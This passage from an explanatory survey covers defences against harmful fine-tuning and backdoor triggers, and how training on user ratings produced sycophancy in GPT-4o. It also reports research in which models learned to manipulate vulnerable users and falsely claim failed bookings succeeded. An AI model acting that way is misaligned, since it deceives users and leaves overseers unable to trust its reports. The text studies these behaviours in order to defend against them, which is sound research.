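In An and colleagues' tests on purely harmful data, this loss reduced attack success on Llama 2 7B from 87.8% to 25.2%. It worked less well when the harmful part could come later in an example. An and colleagues therefore developed dual-reference fine-tuning (DR-SFT), which makes no assumption about position. The provider deliberately trains an unsafe copy of the model on harmful data. For each token in the customer's data, the software compares the probability from the safe original, p₊, with the probability from the unsafe copy, p₋. At the small β that An and colleagues used, the token's effect on the weights is multiplied by approximately:

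min( 1, 2p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) )

If the safe model and the unsafe copy both give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.4, the factor is 1 and the token counts fully. If the safe model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe copy gives it 0.49, the factor is 0.04. The table shows attack success after training on examples that combine harmful answers with mathematics or with summaries of conversations.

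| Model and ordinary task | No defence | Lisa | Constrained fine-tuning | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 42.2% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 77.2% | 65.5% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 81.2% | 57.7% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, summaries | 83.3% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 91.5% | 72.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
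| Gemma 3 4B, summaries | 90.0% | 82.4% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

DR-SFT did best in every row, though it lowered the summary scores by one to three points. But an attack success rate of 75.4% is hardly protection, and the 1.3% for Llama 2 is the exception. The method also depends on what the unsafe copy has learned. If that copy never learned to help with fraud, the two models will give similar probabilities to fraudulent replies, and training will treat those replies as ordinary text.

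### Limiting the direction of change

AsFT restricts where the weights can move. It takes the difference d between a model's weights after and before its safety training, and treats this as a safe direction. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, and C is the operation that keeps only the part of a change along d, the loss is:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a model with two weights and d = (1, 0), the penalised part of a change of (3, 4) is (0, 4), which adds 4λ to the loss.

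Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2's weights could move 13 times as far along d as in a harmful direction before the model became unsafe. The penalty cut the average harmful score on their poisoned datasets from 21.5% to 4.1%, while accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 83%. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the score from 73.6% to 15.2%.

These results are good, but the explanation is less certain. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to d, but most unrelated directions are also almost perpendicular to d in a space with millions of dimensions. A penalty on movement outside d discourages most changes to the weights, so part of the benefit may come from keeping them close to their original values. A comparison with a method that only limits total movement would have tested this, but none of the six methods compared does that.

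AsFT needs the weights from before safety training, which a provider has for its own models. Without them, AsFT can estimate a harmful direction from harmful data, but this version protected less well. It scored 9.0% on average, where lower is better, on datasets where the standard version scored 3.2%.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Antibody uses the model's own refusals to judge the customer's data. For each example, the software compares the probability of the uploaded answer y with that of a standard refusal:

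s = log( p_θ(y | x) / p_θ(refusal | x) )

It then converts the scores of all the examples in a batch into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A well-trained model should find a refusal more likely than a fraudulent answer, which gives the fraudulent example a low score. Here is a batch of four examples with invented scores and τ = 1:

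| Example | Score s | exp(s) | Ordinary weight | Antibody's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a meeting | 2.0 | 7.39 | 25% | 50.5% |
| Answer a supplier | 1.5 | 4.48 | 25% | 30.6% |
| Ask for a late payment | 1.0 | 2.72 | 25% | 18.6% |
| Help a sender commit fraud | −3.0 | 0.05 | 25% | 0.3% |

The fraudulent example has roughly a seventieth of its ordinary weight, but small effects can add up over many batches. If the model gradually becomes more willing to help with fraud and the example's score rises to 1.0, its weight rises to 15.7%, which speeds up the damage.

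Antibody therefore prepares the model before any customer data arrive. Like Booster, it looks for weights at which a harmful training step barely lowers the harmful loss. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, so that the scores stay reliable. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Llama 2 7B, using mathematics data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The preparation reduced the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weighting lowered it to 4.4%, and adding the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%. Accuracy in mathematics was 15.1%, compared with 10.9% after ordinary training.

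Protection was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday instructions. The harmful score fell only from 39.5% to 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa. This was a single run with 100 passes through the data, but a company's mail archive is probably more like varied instructions than mathematics problems. Harmfulness also began to rise significantly at a step size of 0.0001, which is Huang and colleagues' default and ten times the step size in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests.

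The weighting makes fine-tuning less effective for some honest customers. If a security company wants the model to stop refusing legitimate questions about malware, its most useful examples are the ones the model is still likely to refuse. Antibody would give them little weight because a refusal is likely, which is also why it gives little weight to examples of fraud.

### Preventing emergent misalignment

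Comparing answers with refusals is unlikely to help against emergent misalignment, because the bad examples often answer harmless questions. A model has no reason to refuse a question about car maintenance, so Antibody could weight a dangerous answer almost as heavily as a sound one.

In inoculation prompting, the provider adds to the training prompts a request for the fault in the data, such as an instruction to write insecure code, and omits it once the model is in use. Producing insecure code during training then means following instructions, so fitting the data should require less change to the model's general behaviour. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this reasoning, since insecure code presented as educational did not cause broad misbehaviour.

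The provider must know what is wrong with the data to write the request. If it also knows which examples are bad, deleting them is simpler, so the method makes most sense when the fault is spread throughout data that the customer otherwise wants. The misbehaviour may also return when a later prompt resembles the training request, and a test without such prompts would not detect this.

Adding a trait's internal vector during fine-tuning, as in *Persona Vectors*, also requires the provider to name the trait in advance. Diluting the bad data and retraining on good examples are simpler, but neither has proved fully reliable.

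### Repairing the trained model

A provider can also train the model normally and try to remove the damage afterwards. Antidote does this by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. It runs harmful examples through the trained model and gives each weight a score:

hⱼ = |wⱼ| × average size of the input to weight j

Antidote removes a fixed share of the weights, choosing those with the highest scores. The score is the weight multiplied by its average input, so a weight of 0.2 with an average input of 5 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.8 with an average input of 0.1 scores 0.08.

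When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Huang and colleagues reduced Llama 2 7B's harmful score on a sentiment task from 79.4% to 64.6% by pruning weights, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. On mathematics, the harmful score fell from 77.8% to 65.3% and accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%. Pruning more of the weights made the model safer but worse at its task. The starting model was weakly protected. Its harmful score was 52.3% even after fine-tuning without harmful examples, so no repair could be expected to bring the score near zero.

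A check in the Antidote paper casts doubt on whether the method finds specifically harmful weights. Choosing the weights to remove using harmless data gave an average harmful score of 68.5%, compared with 67.4% using harmful data. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing important weights in general.

In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues reported a much stronger repair from training the damaged model for ten passes on a single example, a harmful question paired with a refusal. The table shows attack success before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

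| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair brought each model back to roughly its original level or slightly below. A model that was poorly protected before fine-tuning, such as Mistral, therefore still had a substantial weakness. When the researchers repaired models that had learned a customer's task, performance on that task changed by at most 0.3 points. The repair took about a minute of computing on a Llama 2 model, which weakens the argument that providers can't afford to repeat safety training for every customer, at least if one example is enough.

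To explain why one example can have such a large effect, Zhang and colleagues analysed the weight changes that refusal examples would produce in training. In four models, 20 directions accounted for 86–95% of these changes, measured by squared size. Different refusal examples also changed the weights in similar directions. This fits the earlier finding that a single internal direction can control many refusals.

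The protection depends on which safety example is used. On a damaged Llama 2 model, three refusals of general requests left attack success at 0.0–0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about financial advice at 15.2%. Adding more safety examples brought little further protection and noticeably reduced performance on the customer's task. The main tests of usefulness contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they don't show whether a model trained repeatedly to refuse one question will start refusing too much.

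### Testing the result

Before releasing the customised email assistant, the provider should test that particular model and not rely on results for the method. Cao and colleagues found that even the random seed can change the outcome considerably. The provider also needs to test how well the model performs the customer's task, and to check for over-refusal and several kinds of broad misbehaviour.

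Testing a model with a list of harmful requests can still miss a hidden trigger. An and colleagues trained Llama 2 on data in which ordinary mathematics questions acted as the trigger. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time without the trigger and 85.5% with it. DR-SFT reduced the success rate with the trigger to 26.3%, which is still far too high for a model that looks safe in ordinary tests.

A provider can also look for triggers while the model is in use. A detector called BEAT combines each incoming request with a harmful question and measures how much the model's response to that question changes. Its developers reported near-perfect results, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that it caught at most 2% of triggered requests on five models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. However, three of the five had no safety training, so they rarely refused harmful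 questions even without a trigger, and BEAT had little change to detect.

### The same defences under common conditions

The survey also tested several defences against attacks they were not designed to stop. It used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Only the instruction-tuned versions had safety training. Two of the defences use ideas similar to AsFT's. SaLoRA keeps an adapter's updates perpendicular to directions important for safety, while Safe LoRA adjusts the finished adapter towards the safe direction. The table gives attack success with and without each defence.

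| Defence | Attack | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | 5% harmful examples | Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 84% |
| Retraining on 50 refusals | Planted trigger | Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 88% |
| Retraining on 50 refusals | Planted trigger | Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 6% |
| Antidote | Planted trigger | Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 84% | 44% |
| Antidote | Planted trigger | Llama 3B, base | 64% | 98% |
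| Safe LoRA | Planted trigger | Qwen 4B, base | 62% | 36% |
| Safe LoRA | Harmful adapter merged after training | Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 91% | 91% |

The survey concludes that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely covers attacks from another. Its clearest example is a test of three defences applied before fine-tuning, including Vaccine and RepNoise. A later attack on the vectors that represent individual tokens succeeded at least 98% of the time against every combination of model and defence. This matters to people who download models, but a customer who can only upload data cannot edit those vectors directly.

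Antidote's worst result is also less relevant to a provider, because it came from a base model with little safety training for pruning to restore, and a provider would normally start from an instruction-tuned model. The failure of the 50 refusals is more worrying, because it involved an instruction-tuned model and an attack that works through training data. Retraining raised the trigger's success rate in four of the five models tested. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues used a single refusal to reduce a trigger's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 92.7% to 0%. The model, trigger and training settings all differed, so a provider can't assume that a single refusal would have worked in the survey's experiments.

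Small differences between the survey's results mean little, because it tested the planted trigger on only 50 requests per model and the attack's success rate without any defence varied between experiments. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, that rate was 56% in one experiment, 4% in another and 8% in a third. The survey did not test AsFT, Antibody, DR-SFT or the one-example repair, so it provides no independent check on their developers' results.

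Defences from different phases can be combined, but adding another doesn't always help. Huang and colleagues found that using Vaccine before Antidote lowered the average harmful score from 63.4% to 61.0%, but adding Lisa as well raised it to 62.7%.

### Attackers who know the defence

Data filters have been tested against data designed to get past them, by Davies and colleagues on OpenAI's service and by An and colleagues in their experiments. Constrained fine-tuning has been tested against data that exploit its focus on the first tokens, but nobody in that experiment revised the attack to get past it.

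The evidence for the newer methods comes mainly from fixed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues varied Antibody's step size, the number of passes and the share of harmful data. Yang and colleagues tested AsFT with two known jailbreaks and with up to 60% harmful data. These tests cover careless customers and simple attacks better than they cover an attacker who knows the method and adjusts the upload after each failure.

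Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the one-example repair against an adaptive attacker. They assumed the attacker knew which question the provider would use, so they planted a harmful answer to it in the training data. The repair still reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 95.8% to 0%. An attacker with repeated access to the service could study the repaired model and try again, but each attempt would require another training job that the provider could inspect.

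## Learning from users' conversations and ratings in practice

When a provider trains its main model on users' chats and ratings, users can change the model that everyone gets, usually without meaning to, whereas a customer who uploads bad data to a fine-tuning service damages only one customised model. The best-documented case of users affecting a main model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

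### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

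OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

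In an example with invented numbers, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though the users' ratings are the same.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on them whether or not its answers are better, so the trial was a poor check on the new signal. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it trusted the user data over the testers.

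In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later said that problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch even when the user trial went well. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

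The return to balanced answers after the rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but much weaker evidence that the ratings contributed. To isolate their effect, OpenAI would have needed to train the same update with and without them, and neither account reports such a comparison. OpenAI says only that ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

Most of the protections developed against injection and harmful fine-tuning would not have helped. Training on an instruction hierarchy does not address this case, because no outsider's instruction competed with the user's. A filter for harmful data would have caught little, because a thumbs-up on a kind reply does not look harmful. Developers could in principle have used the method in *Persona Vectors* to compare the new version's internal activity with the old one's, but only if they had thought to look for sycophancy. The most direct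 protection would have been a main reward signal strong enough to outweigh the ratings.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested how far training on ratings could change a model's behaviour. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models simulated the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

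They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits this kind of data because it needs only a single rating for each response, not a choice between two responses. Its loss for a response y to an input x is:

L(θ) = 1 − σ( fβ(r − z₀) ), with r = log( p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )

The rating f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As in DPO, r measures how much more likely the response is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. z₀ measures how far the model's responses to x have moved from the copy's on average, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 0 and training has made a flattering reply 20 times as likely, r is about 3. The loss has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.43 if the user liked the reply, whatever the reason, and risen to 0.57 if the user disliked it.

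Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so. In another setting, users asked it to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

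When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and give them harmful answers, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A provider that read a random sample of conversations would probably see almost nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two main protections. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. A filter model that removed harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task, filtering led the trained model to stop lying about bookings and instead steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

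Standard tests often missed the damage. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity frequently stayed about the same after training, and in the 2% experiment they matched the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores without reducing the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. These findings make OpenAI's good test results before its April launch less surprising.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The descriptions of vulnerable users usually implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made it easy for the model to identify them, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this hint. They also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that ratings can teach a model targeted manipulation, but not that this has happened in any product.

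Keeping each person's feedback out of the shared weights is one way to protect other users. The method in *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns a user's preferences from that user's own history and leaves the model frozen. It assumes that people who correct a response are, on average, trying to get one that satisfies them more, so someone who enjoys flattery could still get more of it. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate version of the model for each user would make manipulation worse.

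### Claims planted through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who is trying to corrupt the model, which nobody in those simulations was doing. This attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit the model's responses.

The attack exploits the randomness in a model's output. If the model is about equally likely to answer a prompt with a false statement or a harmless one, the attacker can consistently reward the false one. The balance matters because a response the model already gives nearly every time can hardly become more likely. After training, the model can also favour the false statement when other people ask questions that contain none of the attacker's text.

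The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model, with KTO on a mixture of planted and ordinary ratings. They then asked it questions with two possible answers and counted how often it gave the planted answer the higher probability.

| Planted content | Planted ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without planted ratings | With planted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about fictional things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
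| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure program code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

When the attacker could also write the responses, the first figure rose to 97%. General ability hardly changed in any of these tests, so a standard ability test would not have revealed the attack.

The results are less alarming than the paper's wording in two respects. The test offered two possible answers, so 51% means the model preferred the false claim about half the time. That is a large increase from 5%, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would bring up the claim in an ordinary conversation. Hilel and colleagues also write that a few hundred planted ratings are enough to produce insecure code, but their code experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the data.

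The results are also hard to apply to a large service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and the largest set of ordinary ratings in the experiment had 10,000. Those ratings came from a dataset Zephyr had already been trained on, so they may have counteracted the attack less than new ratings would. However, Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples matters more than their share, which suggests that size alone is weak protection. Hilel and colleagues tested one small model and one training method, and they note that commercial providers may already filter out such attacks.

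A provider could limit how much any one person's ratings affect the weights, for example by training with user-level differential privacy. A cap on the number of ratings per account would also help, although it is a system-level protection. An attacker with many accounts could weaken both. Neither of OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o update describes such a limit.

### What providers may keep and use

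The provider's terms determine which conversations can be used for training. In a 2025 comparison of six American developers, King and colleagues found that all six appeared to train on chats by default and that some kept the data indefinitely. A conversation could therefore be used to train a model that did not exist when the conversation took place. The data could include health and biometric information that people had disclosed in chats.

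King and colleagues assessed the policies mainly against California's consumer privacy law and concluded that they often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. Opting out also has exceptions, such as OpenAI's rule on rated conversations. The policies date from 2025, and companies may have changed them since.

### The enzyme dispute

This uncertainty led to a dispute in autumn 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude models had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that became the basis of gene editing. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 AI agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours.

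Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings, but had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and entered important results into them. Mestre was concerned that this work might have guided the model or might be used to train later ones, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, which summarises a New York Times report. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

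Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. The statement about training seems broader than the company's terms, which allow training on some users' chats, but it may apply only to particular models or types of account.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence that the team's chats reached the model. Both groups were studying natural enzymes, so they could have found the same ones independently. A private label or an unusual mistake from the team's notes would be much stronger evidence, because the model could not have found it in the genetic sequences. Anthropic could also search its training data for the team's text and publish the instructions its scientists gave the agents.

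If the chats had reached the training data, user-level differential privacy could have limited any one researcher's influence on the model, though less effectively if several colleagues had entered the same results. Excluding the chats from training would have been simpler and more reliable. Neither measure would have helped if Anthropic's scientists had learned of the work some other way, because protections inside a model don't control what its developer's staff can read.

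### Fine-tuning services in 2026

Businesses that want a model to learn from their own data have fewer choices than a year ago. OpenAI is gradually closing its fine-tuning service, and in July it stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

Customers already had few models to choose from. A developer wrote in the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that customers could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on example answers and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. If that list was complete, customers could not fine-tune any GPT-5 model through the service. OpenAI also scheduled customised versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

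Google still lets customers fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing AI-written code, reported after OpenAI's announcement in May that businesses could also fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Tessl didn't specify which Claude models were available, and its article is a weak source for current terms.

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it is not evidence that the company considers fine-tuning too dangerous. It lists dates and replacement models but does not commit OpenAI to safety-testing the versions that stay in use. Those tests matter because researchers have got harmful data past OpenAI's checks more than once. Customers also have fewer ways to test models themselves, since OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November.

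The suggested replacements are ordinary models such as GPT-5.4 mini. If a company moves its email assistant to one of these, the assistant loses what the old version had learned from the company's archive, including any hidden trigger. The trigger could return if the company then trains the replacement on the same archive elsewhere.
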